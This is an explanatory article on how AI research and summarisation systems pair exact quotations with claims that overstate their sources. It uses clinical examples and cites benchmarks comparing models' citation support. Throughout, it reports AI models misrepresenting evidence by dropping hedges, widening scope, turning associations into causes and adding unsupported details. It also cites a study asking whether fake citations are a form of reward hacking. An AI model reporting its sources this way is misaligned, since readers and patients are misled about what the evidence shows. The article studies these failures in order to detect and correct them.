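# Overstated claims with accurate quotations in AI-written reports

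## What an accurate quotation does and does not establish

Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can each answer a question with a long written report that cites web pages and papers. Some systems quote their sources word for word, so that a reader can check a statement without searching through the source. But the quotation can be accurate even when the sentence it accompanies overstates the source. That sentence may leave out a hedge such as "may", extend a result to people who were not studied, or add a figure that is not in the quoted passage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models clinical questions and found that Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%.

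### How a report with citations comes about

A language model system that searches, reads and writes a long report with citations is usually called a deep research agent. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into planning, evidence acquisition, analysis and reporting. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version with two tools. A search returns a title, a web address and a short snippet for each hit, and a fetch returns the text of a page. The agent uses both repeatedly until it has a pool of documents to write from.

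Readers of a finished report never see how passages were selected before the writing began. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator assigns tasks and reader agents extract short passages, each traceable to its source. An aggregator merges the passages for each task into a mini-report, discarding duplicates and weak evidence, and a writer then composes the final text. A finding may be reworded several times in this process, and a condition that a reader agent leaves out of its passage may never reach the writer. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) contrasts deep research with shorter systems that typically produce an answer directly from the retrieved evidence. Those systems have fewer steps at which a condition can be lost.

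Grounding means making a model write from retrieved sources and tie its statements to them, but it does not guarantee that the sources support those statements. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that, on average across the systems it tested, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated statements.

A claim is a checkable statement that a report makes in its own words. An evidence span is the exact source passage that the report quotes or points to in support of a claim. Evidence fully supports a claim when it establishes every part of the claim at the stated strength and scope, and partially supports it when it establishes only some parts. Scope means the people, conditions, doses, times and settings to which the claim applies.

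*Dr.Credit* (2026) includes an example in its instructions for a model judge, a language model that decides whether evidence supports a claim. The claim is that A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, and the only source supplied reads "A launched in 2024." The source supports only the launch date, so the support is partial. The judge may not use outside knowledge, so the verdict stays partial even if A did raise the money and the judge learned this in training.

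### Four questions about a citation

People who say that they have "checked the citations" may mean any of four things:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Are the quoted words in it?
3. Do those words, read in context, support the claim?
4. Does the whole body of cited evidence support the report's conclusion?

An accurate quotation may support only part of a claim. In an invented example, a report claims that "Drug X lowers the risk of stroke in all patients with high blood pressure" and quotes this sentence from a trial: "In adults aged 65 to 74 with high blood pressure, Drug X lowered the risk of stroke." The trial exists, and the quotation matches it word for word. The quotation partly supports the claim, because the drug, the disease and the direction of the effect are the same in both. It does not support the word "all", because the trial enrolled only people aged 65 to 74.

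Suppose the same report later cites a second hypothetical trial, which enrolled patients under 50 and found no difference between Drug X and a placebo. The report describes this trial correctly, but then concludes that Drug X is an effective way to prevent stroke in people with high blood pressure. One of the cited trials favours this conclusion, but the cited evidence as a whole is narrower and more mixed than the conclusion.

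### Existence and wording

A reader can usually find out whether a source exists by looking it up. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a link was dead, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy meant that the page had once existed. They classed dead links with no copy as invented, and these made up between 3% and 13% of addresses, depending on the system. The inference is good but imperfect, because the archive has never crawled some real pages.

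Lookups in bibliographic databases have the same weakness. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from works its databases do not cover. Checkers must also decide what counts as existing. The study counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but counts a real title paired with another work's authors as fabricated, because that citation matches no actual work.

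Published rates of invented citations measure only whether the cited sources exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents, and counted a citation as hallucinated only if it matched no real case or carried another case's name. They describe their rates as a lower bound because they did not count real cases cited for something the court never held.

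Software can determine whether the quoted words are in the source by comparing strings of characters, but the comparison needs some tolerance. Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation that matches exactly or that matches after a program has standardized capitals, dashes, quotation marks and spacing. They also accept an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appear in the source in the order quoted.

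Requiring a quotation to match one unbroken string in the source rejects some good quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which built a question set from Canadian statutes, found on manual inspection that the model it used often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and left out the text between. Lawyers routinely quote statutes this way. The strict test would have classed these quotations as fabricated, so the project added a tier for quotations whose fragments each occur verbatim in the act.

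String matching detects misquotations more reliably than a person reading for meaning. Liu and colleagues made their test misquotations by replacing one or two words with near-synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". Because the meaning stays the same, a person skimming the text could easily miss the change, but string matching detects it immediately.

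But the comparison doesn't check what the quotation omits. A report that quoted only the last seven words of the invented trial's sentence, "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke", would pass at the strictest setting even though it left out the age group.

### Why exact quotation leaves the claim free

A builder can make misquotation almost impossible while the model is writing, rather than only checking quotations afterwards. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind question-answering model that works this way. GopherCite writes each answer to a fixed template, with a claim followed by a document's title and a quotation from that document. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. During the quotation, a small program allows only tokens that begin, continue or end a passage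 in the retrieved documents, but it does not restrict the claim.

The template splits the probability of an answer into two factors. With $q$ for the question and $c$ for the retrieved documents,

$$P(\text{claim}, \text{quote} \mid q, c) = P(\text{claim} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{quote} \mid \text{claim}, q, c).$$

The block on tokens affects only the second factor. The formula also shows that the model writes the claim first and then picks a quotation to go with it. If the claim covers all patients but the documents contain only a trial in one age group, the block ensures that the model quotes the trial exactly, but it has no effect on the word "all" in the claim.

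Menick and colleagues describe their method as having two parts, "one mechanical and one human". The mechanical part guarantees that the quotation's wording is accurate. For the human part, they asked raters whether each quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true, and trained the model on those ratings. Such training makes well-supported claims more likely but does not guarantee them.

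Commercial tools make the same distinction. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, promises that citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, because software extracts the cited text from them. The promise does not cover the model's own statement, which sits in a separate block of text. In one of the documentation's sample responses, the statement is "water is essential" and the cited text is "Water is essential for life." The pointer is valid and nobody would be misled, but the statement is slightly broader than its evidence.

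### Support is a judgement about meaning

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) offers a simple test of whether a source supports a statement. The statement passes if an ordinary hearer would agree with it once "According to" and the name of the source are placed in front. Anyone who has read the trial's sentence would reject "According to the trial, Drug X lowers the risk of stroke in all patients with high blood pressure". Comparing strings cannot establish this, because the judgment depends on how "adults aged 65 to 74" relates to "all patients".

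The most common mistake is probably to accept a source because it deals with the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a work on legal citations, instructs a model judge to count a citation only if the cited page supports the specific claim, and a page on the same area of law is not enough. Liu and colleagues describe a real defence brief in Pennsylvania that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about what a plaintiff must show concerning defamatory words. The decision exists, but they report that it contains no opinion on that point.

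In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between these standards. For the strongest models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at least 94% of the cited links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in 39% to 77% of cases. The researchers used models to judge both topic and factual support. They calibrated the factual-support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which is a modest check for such an important figure.

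Checking a report's conclusion takes more than comparing one claim with its quotation, because the conclusion rests on everything the report cites, including sources it quoted accurately for some other purpose. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the word "smoothing" for conclusions more decisive or broader than the cited documents, taken together, warrant. Even a check against all the cited documents misses evidence that the report never cited. Menick and colleagues mention the case of a study that looks convincing to a reader who has not heard that several others failed to replicate it. Catching that requires a search beyond the report's own sources.

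### False, unshown and overstated claims

If a quotation does not adequately support a claim, the claim may be false, but it may also be true. If the claim is stronger than anything the report cites, a checker cannot tell which from the report.

A quotation can support an answer that is false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. The question comes from an adversarial set on which raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. Zhang and colleagues point out that a clinical claim may also be correct even though its quotation does not fully support it. They measure verifiability, which is whether a reader can confirm the claim from the quotations supplied.

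Some true claims cannot be supported by a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would need a list of every president's occupations to support it. The name of a measure can also obscure the difference between support and truth. Onweller and colleagues call their strictest measure factual accuracy, but a statement scores zero on it when the cited page merely fails to mention the fact. Their range of 39% to 77% is therefore the share of statements that the cited pages support, not the share that are true.

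A claim is overstated when it is stronger than the evidence cited for it. Drug X may well prevent strokes in people of forty, but the invented report's claim is still overstated because the one trial it quotes provides no evidence about them. If one of the report's other sources showed the same benefit in younger and older patients, the claim is sound and the checker should replace the quotation with a better one. Otherwise, the checker should narrow the claim to adults aged 65 to 74.

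### The order of the checks

It makes sense to do the easiest checks first, since there is no point in weighing the meaning of words that the source does not contain. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a procedure for examiners of computing dissertations, follows this order. It confirms that each reference exists, then compares its authors, year and venue with the record. After that, it samples the surviving citations, chiefly those behind the dissertation's central claims, to see whether the cited passages support the claims.

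When a report quotes its sources, the checker first confirms that each source exists and contains the quoted words. Software can do most of this. The checker next compares each claim with the quoted words alone, which requires only the report, and then reads the text around the quotation in case the source goes on to limit or withdraw what the quoted words assert. If the source is a scientific paper, the checker also compares the scope of the claim with the people and conditions the researchers studied. The checker judges the report's conclusions last, because this requires considering all the cited sources together.

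## The kinds of overstatement and how to recognise them

An overstated claim usually repeats most of the words of its evidence, so a checker who compares whole sentences can easily miss the difference. It helps to compare the two phrase by phrase, in both directions. A phrase in the evidence with no counterpart in the claim is a loss, and a phrase in the claim with no counterpart in the evidence is an addition. Losses tend to widen a claim, because phrases such as "over 26 weeks" or "in adults aged 65 to 74" limit it.

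*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. Several of the examples below come from this paper, which quotes one sentence from each text, so a detail missing from a quoted sentence may still appear elsewhere in the summary.

### Ten features to compare

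A report can repeat a finding but leave out the population it applies to. Zhang and colleagues describe a statement about patients with diabetes that becomes a statement about all patients. If a guideline reads "Adults with diabetes should take Drug Y" and the report shortens this to "Adults should take Drug Y", readers without diabetes will think the advice covers them.

Dropping a quantity has a similar effect. A generic is a statement about a whole category without a quantity, such as "children like sweets", which could mean some children, most or all. For example, dulaglutide, a once-weekly injection for type 2 diabetes, was tested in a trial of 154 young people. According to the review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, 51% of those on the drug brought their HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) below 7%, compared with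 14% of those on placebo. A report might turn this into "Dulaglutide brings HbA1c below 7% in young people". A reader would probably not guess that almost half of the treated patients missed that target.

The same trial shows why a claim should include the dose and comparator. In the review, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points on the 0.75 mg dose and 0.9 points on the 1.5 mg dose. MDedge's *Once-weekly dulaglutide improves glycemic control in youths with T2D* (2022), a digest for doctors, gives 1.2 and 1.5 points "vs. placebo". Both sets of figures can be right, because the digest gives the difference from the placebo group, whose average HbA1c must have risen by about 0.6 points. If a report states only "Dulaglutide lowered HbA1c by 1.5 points", a patient will expect a larger fall than either dose produced.

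A time limit is easy to drop because the sentence still sounds complete without it. One abstract reported that, after hip or knee surgery, patients on aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots "within 90 days" than patients on enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing them, with no time limit. A reader may think the researchers showed a lasting advantage.

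A summary can overstate a finding by changing the outcome, even if it keeps the treatment and the disease the same. An abstract on an operation for people with dangerously poor blood flow to the legs concluded that the operation "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" with significant benefits for saving limbs. But surgeons can complete the operation without saving the patient's leg. The abstract may well give figures for limbs elsewhere, but a reader who took its conclusion as the evidence would think it showed a benefit it does not mention.

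The past tense limits a result to the people in the study. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 switched to the present tense and wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which is a claim about coffee drinkers in general.

A report overstates certainty when it drops a hedge or strengthens a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "may consider" becoming "should". If a report changes "Doctors may consider Drug X" to "Doctors should prescribe Drug X", readers mistake an option for a duty. A claim can keep a hedge and still be overstated because it leaves out other details. LLaMA's sentence about enoxaparin begins with "the study suggests" but omits the 90 days, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneralized claims often contained such hedges.

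Changing a single verb can turn a claim of association into a claim of cause. In one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes" among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In ChatGPT-4o's version, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". A woman who reads this will think that changing a habit will protect her, but women with healthier habits may also differ in other ways that affect their risk. The model's sentence also adds that the effect holds "regardless of weight status or genetic predisposition", which is not in the abstract's sentence.

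Going from a description to a recommendation is a longer step, because advice also depends on costs, harms and alternatives. One abstract ended with the statement that its findings "have immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". Readers will credit the researchers with specific advice that the abstract's sentence does not contain. As Peters and Chin-Yee point out, the researchers may have deliberately left out such advice because the evidence was too weak.

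Missing null results are the hardest omissions to notice, because the claim reads well without them. Researchers studying climate disinformation found that it weakened people's belief in climate change. They also tested countermeasures and found "almost no evidence for protective effects of the inoculations". ChatGPT-4's sentence on the main findings mentions the harm but leaves out the inoculations, so someone using it to plan an information campaign would not learn that the countermeasures had barely worked.

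A report can also word a null result so that it sounds favourable. In the dulaglutide trial, body-mass index (BMI) did not differ significantly between the drug and placebo groups. The headline of Healio's trade news report *Dulaglutide improves HbA1c for youths with type 2 diabetes* (2022) continues "without rise in BMI", which sounds like good news, but the same result would disappoint a parent hoping for weight loss.

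### Three published classifications

Researchers were studying exaggeration in science writing before language models wrote much of it. Singha Roy and colleagues cite two earlier works on measuring exaggeration. Pei and Jurgens (2021) measured how certainly writers state scientific findings, and Wright, Pei, Jurgens and Augenstein (2022) modelled how information changes as findings move from papers to news and social media. Three more recent classifications cover text written by language models. They overlap only partly because each compares a different pair of texts.

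Zhang and colleagues compare a claim with the quotation attached to it. Before naming a fault, their model judge must decide whether the claim overstates a point that the quotation makes or adds a point on which the quotation is silent. An added point is an *unsupported addition*. An overstated point gets one of three labels:

- *Strength inflation* raises the certainty of a statement or the force of a recommendation, and includes dropping a hedge.
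- *Scope inflation* loosens or drops a limit on who is covered.
- *Causal upgrade* turns an association into a cause.

Unsupported additions are by far the most common of the four kinds, and they can look like helpful detail. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quotation gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. In another, GLM-5.2 added dose ranges for two statins and a figure of at least 50% for the fall in LDL cholesterol. The quotation contains none of these numbers.

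A claim about all patients counts as scope inflation only if the quotation names a narrower group. If the quotation names no group, or the claim replaces the quotation's group with a different one, the fault is an unsupported addition. The judge also reads the user's question and does not penalise a claim for omitting a condition that the question already supplies. If the question is about a patient with diabetes, for example, the answer need not repeat "in patients with diabetes", although a sentence loses that context if someone later copies it out of the answer.

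Peters and Chin-Yee count a summary as overgeneralised when it goes beyond the wording of the text it summarises. They look for grammatical signs of three shifts: from a quantified statement to a generic, from the past tense to the present, and from description to advice. Because they define generics as present-tense statements, a single sentence often shows the first two shifts at once. They did not check whether the wider statement was true, or whether the original researchers had enough evidence for their own wording.

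Singha Roy and colleagues compare a report's main conclusions with all the documents it cites. They describe three recurring patterns that they noticed when reading the results, though their software doesn't assign these labels. *Unsupported composition* combines separate findings into a stronger conclusion. One report claimed that three techniques for making a large model cheaper to run would together prevent its response times from growing sharply. Each technique can cut costs in particular settings, but the evidence included no test of the combination. *Scope expansion* drops the limits on a result, for example by attributing to a whole class of image models an advantage that some of them showed in particular comparisons. *Premature closure* presents an open question as settled. One claim was that a method "fundamentally resolves" the difficulty of training a model on data that differ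 between institutions. In the cited work, the method reduced the difficulty, but performance still got worse as the differences grew.

The table lines up the categories by the change a checker would see. Some placements are based on the definitions rather than on the researchers' examples.

| Change from evidence to claim | Zhang and colleagues | Peters and Chin-Yee | Singha Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
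| A limit on the people or conditions disappears | Scope inflation (people only) | Shift to a generic | Scope expansion |
| A hedge disappears, or the wording becomes final | Strength inflation | No category | Premature closure |
| A past result becomes a present fact | No category | Shift to the present tense | No category |
| An association becomes a cause | Causal upgrade | No category | No category |
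| A finding becomes advice | Unsupported addition, or strength inflation if the quotation gives weaker advice | Shift to advice | No category |
| A new detail appears | Unsupported addition | No category | No category |
| Separate findings become one conclusion | Unsupported addition | No category | Unsupported composition |

Widening of scope is the only category that appears in all three classifications, and the same sentence can get different labels. Peters and Chin-Yee classify ChatGPT-4o's sentence about diabetes after pregnancy as a shift to the present tense. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, it is a causal upgrade, because the abstract's wording was "associated".

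Zhang and colleagues' judge also gives each claim only one label. When several apply, the order of priority is causal upgrade, scope inflation, strength inflation, then unsupported addition. The words about weight and genetic predisposition in ChatGPT-4o's sentence would therefore not show up in the count. One label per claim is convenient for statistics, but a checker repairing the sentence needs to know everything that is wrong with it. It is better to list the changed features first and attach labels afterwards, if at all.

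None of the three classifications has a category for omitting a null result. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, a claim that accurately reports only the favourable half of a quotation has full support, because the quotation supports every point the claim makes. A checker who looks only for additions and stronger wording will pass such a claim.

### The dulaglutide summary

Peters and Chin-Yee use the dulaglutide trial to show how much a generic statement can leave out. According to the abstract, weekly doses of 0.75 mg and 1.5 mg, taken with or without metformin or basal insulin, both improved blood sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes. Neither dose affected BMI. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for managing blood sugar in young people with the disease.

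| Feature | Abstract's conclusion | Model's summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes | The same | Kept |
| Main outcome | Glycaemic control | The same | Kept |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Absent | Loss |
| Comparator | Placebo | Absent | Loss: "effective" could mean better than other drugs |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Absent | Loss: the benefit has no time limit |
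| Background treatment | With or without metformin or basal insulin | Absent | Loss |
| BMI | No effect | Absent | Loss of a null result |
| Tense | Past | Present | A trial result becomes a general fact |
| Safety | Absent | "safe" | Addition |
| Suitability for use | Absent | "treatment option" | Addition: a step towards advice |

The word "safe" is the most serious change. The conclusion doesn't mention safety, although the trial measured it. According to the review, 69% of the placebo group had adverse events, compared with 75% on the lower dose and 73% on the higher. Nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea were more frequent on the drug, but were mostly mild and soon passed. These results are reassuring about common side effects, but a trial with 154 participants would probably miss a rare one.

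The US Food and Drug Administration has approved dulaglutide for patients with type 2 diabetes aged 10 and older, as noted in the review. A report could cite that approval to support the claim "effective and safe".

Both sentences describe the same population, but "youths with type 2 diabetes" was already shorthand for the trial's entry rules. *Pediatric diabetes update* lists them: a BMI above the 85th percentile for age and sex, an HbA1c between 6.5% and 11.0%, and stable doses of any metformin or insulin. A claim can therefore match a paper's conclusion word for word and still cover people the trial would have excluded.

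### When leaving something out is harmless

To tell harmless compression from overstatement, a checker can put the omitted detail back and ask whether a reader would decide differently after seeing it. For example, the dulaglutide trial took place at 46 centres in nine countries, and few people would call a summary misleading for leaving that out. Singha Roy and colleagues use a similar standard when a claim concedes that it has limits. They instruct the model that searches for counter-evidence to give the highest rating to a concession that hides a result which "would change most readers' decisions", and the lowest to a trivial caveat.

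Applied to the dulaglutide summary, the test separates the losses quite well:

- **Comparator:** This matters to a doctor choosing between dulaglutide and liraglutide, a daily drug also approved for young people, because a trial against placebo does not show which of the two works better.
- **BMI:** The missing result matters too, since everyone in the trial had a high BMI for their age and many probably hoped to lose weight.
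- **Duration:** Twenty-six weeks is short for a disease that people usually have for many years.
- **Background treatment:** This loss is close to harmless, because "with or without" does not limit the result to either group.
- **Dose:** Most readers can do without it, since a doctor would look it up before prescribing.

The result depends on the reader. A parent may care most about BMI, while someone writing a dosing guide needs the dose. It also depends on how much the claim asserts. Singha Roy and colleagues instruct their judge that isolated failures do not count against "X can work", but that one sound counterexample disproves "X always works". By the same reasoning, "Dulaglutide can improve glycaemic control in youths" needs fewer qualifications than LLaMA's sentence.

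Some generics and changes of tense are unlikely to affect a reader's decisions. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such statements are not always a problem, partly because members of the public want to know what a result means for them now. One abstract in their set reported that shedding of a herpes virus "was frequent" after a first infection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed this to "is common" but kept the stage of infection, the group in which shedding was most frequent and the decline over the following year. The change of tense would probably not affect any decision. Peters and Chin-Yee still list the sentence as an overgeneralization, because they hold that someone who asks only for a summary should get claims no broader than the source's. That rule is reasonable for comparing models, since coders can apply it without guessing at readers' decisions, but a person correcting a report would waste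 time fixing such changes.

Passing the test doesn't justify an addition. The reader will assume that the cited source contains the added detail, however minor it seems, so the writer must find evidence for it or delete it.

When a claim fails, the checker can look for the smallest change that would make it faithful. Singha Roy and colleagues' judge grades conclusions by whether they need no change, an added caveat, a change to their scope or certainty, a substantially narrower or more mixed conclusion, or a replacement. LLaMA's sentence needs a change of scope and the removal of "safe": "In a 26-week trial, dulaglutide improved glycaemic control more than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on BMI." This leaves out the dose and the background treatment, which most readers don't need.

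## Checking a claim against the words quoted for it

A checker can divide a claim into separate points and look for the words in the quotation that support each one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 5's advice on aspirin in pregnancy. The quotation given for this advice supports the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not the start at 12 weeks' gestation.

A reader can't tell from the quotation alone whether the model invented the starting week or found it elsewhere in the source. The quoted words come from a recommendation in *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025). The notes on that recommendation describe a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) in which aspirin taken after 12 weeks' gestation cut the risk of pre-eclampsia by about 15% in people at moderate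 or high risk. A later passage describes aspirin as the only routinely recommended treatment shown to lower the risk when such people take it from 12 weeks.

The model's claim is therefore sound, but the quotation is poorly chosen. Adding the later passage would fix this without changing the claim. Zhang and colleagues measured how often models leave points unsupported, then searched the sources for the missing evidence.

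### The test

Zhang and colleagues wanted the differences between models to come from writing and quoting rather than from searching. They used four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions about each of 74 subsections, 222 in all. One question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the material with a patient. For example, the second question for a subsection on classifying blood pressure described a 62-year-old man with obesity and diabetes whose reading was 145/90, and asked which category applied to him.

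DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models received the same selection. Every question came from a known subsection, so the researchers could check the selections. Over three trial runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose an average of 4.2 sections per question and included the right one 91.9% of the time. That figure is conservative because a different section that answers the question equally well counts as a miss.

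The prompt required each model to answer in two or three short sentences, using only the sections supplied. The model had to write each claim as a complete sentence and then attach a marker containing a "SHORT verbatim passage" from one section. The answer had to read as complete advice with every marker deleted, so a model could not use a quotation in place of its own claim.

### Four checks on each answer

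1. **Finding the claims.** A program removes the markers, splits the answer into sentences and drops fragments shorter than 15 characters. DeepSeek V4 Flash then keeps the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim and discards transitions, questions and refusals. Of the 674 sentences that Claude Opus 5 wrote, 658 passed.
2. **Citation coverage.** A citation counts only for the claim sentence nearest before it. A claim with no citation of its own fails here.
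3. **Verbatim match.** A program looks for each quotation in the section cited and removes any that it cannot find, allowing for differences in formatting and for ellipses.
4. **Support.** A model judge, again DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads the question, the claim and the remaining quotations. It decides whether they support the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradict it. The verdict is the majority of three attempts.

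The judge must not treat the question as evidence. A contradiction on one point outweighs support on all the others. When the judge cannot decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

The *certified claim rate* is the share of claims that pass every check:

$$\text{certified claim rate} = \frac{\text{claims with full support from verbatim quotations}}{\text{all claims}}$$

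For Claude Opus 5 this is 244/658, or 37.1%. The strict support rate divides the same 244 claims by the 645 that had at least one verbatim quotation, which gives 37.8%. The lenient support rate also counts claims with partial support.

Models can rank differently under the two denominators. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a strict support rate of 44.1%, higher than Opus 5's. But only 56.5% of Haiku's claims had a verbatim quotation, so its certified claim rate is 24.9%.

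The first two checks also penalise some habits of style. Contrary to the prompt, Haiku often quoted evidence instead of using its own words, and only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims. GPT-4.1-mini tended to group its citations at the end of the answer. If each citation could cover up to five claim sentences instead of one, GPT-4.1-mini's coverage would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%. Opus 5's coverage would rise only from 98.0% to 98.3%, so the rule for assigning citations does not explain Opus 5's low certified rate.

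### Results for the fourteen models

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Strict support rate | Certified claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5% | 62.4% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 60.5% | 59.2% |
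| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5% | 38.5% | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.2% | 40.3% | 36.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 24.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 55.2% | 38.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 36.2% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verbatim quotation to at least 90% of their claims. The other three, all lightweight models, either left out citations or misquoted. Only 69.0% of Haiku's citations, for instance, passed the verbatim check, while all 1,065 of Opus 5's passed.

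Among the eleven models that quoted reliably, strict support ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5-mini. Their lenient rates, which give partial support full credit, were all at least 98.2%, so a benchmark that used this measure would hardly distinguish them. Across all fourteen models, only two of the 7,049 claims with verbatim quotations contradicted the quoted text.

A model's size or reputation poorly predicts its rank in the table. GPT-5-mini came first and Claude Opus 5 came eighth, even though Opus 5 was one of only two models whose quotations all passed the verbatim check.

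### Missing evidence and overstatement

When a claim lacks full support, the judge also records whether the claim added a point or overstated one. Zhang and colleagues ran a further test on claims that were only partly supported because they added a point. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the question, the claim and all the guideline sections that the original model had read, and told it to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim or report that there were none. A program then confirmed that the copied passages were in the guidelines.

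For Claude Opus 5, this search found support for 316 of 345 claims. The following breakdown of the model's 658 claims is calculated from the paper's tables.

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The quotations fully supported the claim | 244 | 37.1% |
| The claim added a point, and the search found evidence for it | 316 | 48.0% |
| The claim added a point, and no evidence was recovered | 31 | 4.7% |
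| The claim overstated strength (40), scope (9) or cause (5) | 54 | 8.2% |
| The claim had no verbatim quotation | 13 | 2.0% |
| Total | 658 | 100% |

The 31 unrecovered claims include two that had no support at all, which the researchers left out of the search.

Of the 414 Opus 5 claims that failed certification, 316, or about three-quarters, needed more quotation but no change of wording. Only 54, about one in twelve of all its claims, were stronger than their quotations supported. The 37.1% certification rate therefore does not mean that Opus 5 misrepresented its sources in almost two-thirds of its claims.

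The certified claim rate is also a poor guide to how often a model overstates. Gemini 3.8 Flash's certified rate is twice Claude Sonnet 5's, but by the judge's labels, 7.2% of Gemini's quoted claims overstated strength, scope or cause, compared with 3.7% of Sonnet's. Sonnet did, however, leave points without evidence more often. Across all fourteen models, these overstatements ranged from 2.4% of quoted claims for GPT-5.4-mini to 11.3% for Haiku.

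Counting recovered claims as supported also brings the stronger models closer together. GPT-5.4 rises from 75.6% to 92.7% and Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the gap between them falls from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. Most of the original gap came from how well each model chose its quotations. The prompt's request for short quotations probably contributed, since most models did better when the researchers asked for passages that supported every point. Haiku reaches only 38.6% after recovery, because the search could not recover claims that had no valid quotation.

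The split between missing evidence and overstatement is best treated as approximate, partly because a short quotation can hide an overstatement of scope. The aspirin quotation omits the subject of its sentence, "Individuals with hypertension who are planning a pregnancy or who become pregnant". If a model attached it to a claim about all pregnant women, the judge would have to record an added point, because the quoted words don't mention a narrower group. The search for evidence should then fail, since the guideline text doesn't support the whole claim, and the claim would be counted among the 31 rather than the 54.

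The search may also accept passages that do not support the claim. It relies on the same model as the support judge, and the human annotators did not check its results. The program that confirms the passages are genuine does not check for support. Passages from different parts of a guideline may also concern different patients. In the aspirin example, the recommendation is for people with hypertension, while the passage with the starting week is about people at moderate or greater risk of pre-eclampsia. The two can be combined only because Jones and colleagues also write that chronic hypertension carries a high risk of pre-eclampsia.

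Zhang and colleagues did not run the search on the 54 overstated claims. Guidelines often discuss a treatment more than once, so a claim that uses "should" where its quotation has "may consider" could be supported by a stronger recommendation elsewhere in the guideline.

Someone correcting a report should search the cited source before rewriting a claim, and check that any passage found there concerns the same people and conditions as the claim.

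### The effect of sentence length

A long sentence usually makes more points than a short one, and it is fully supported only if the evidence covers every point. If a quotation covers each point with probability $p$, independently of the others, it covers all $n$ points with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, a claim with two points is fully supported 81% of the time, and a claim with five points 59% of the time.

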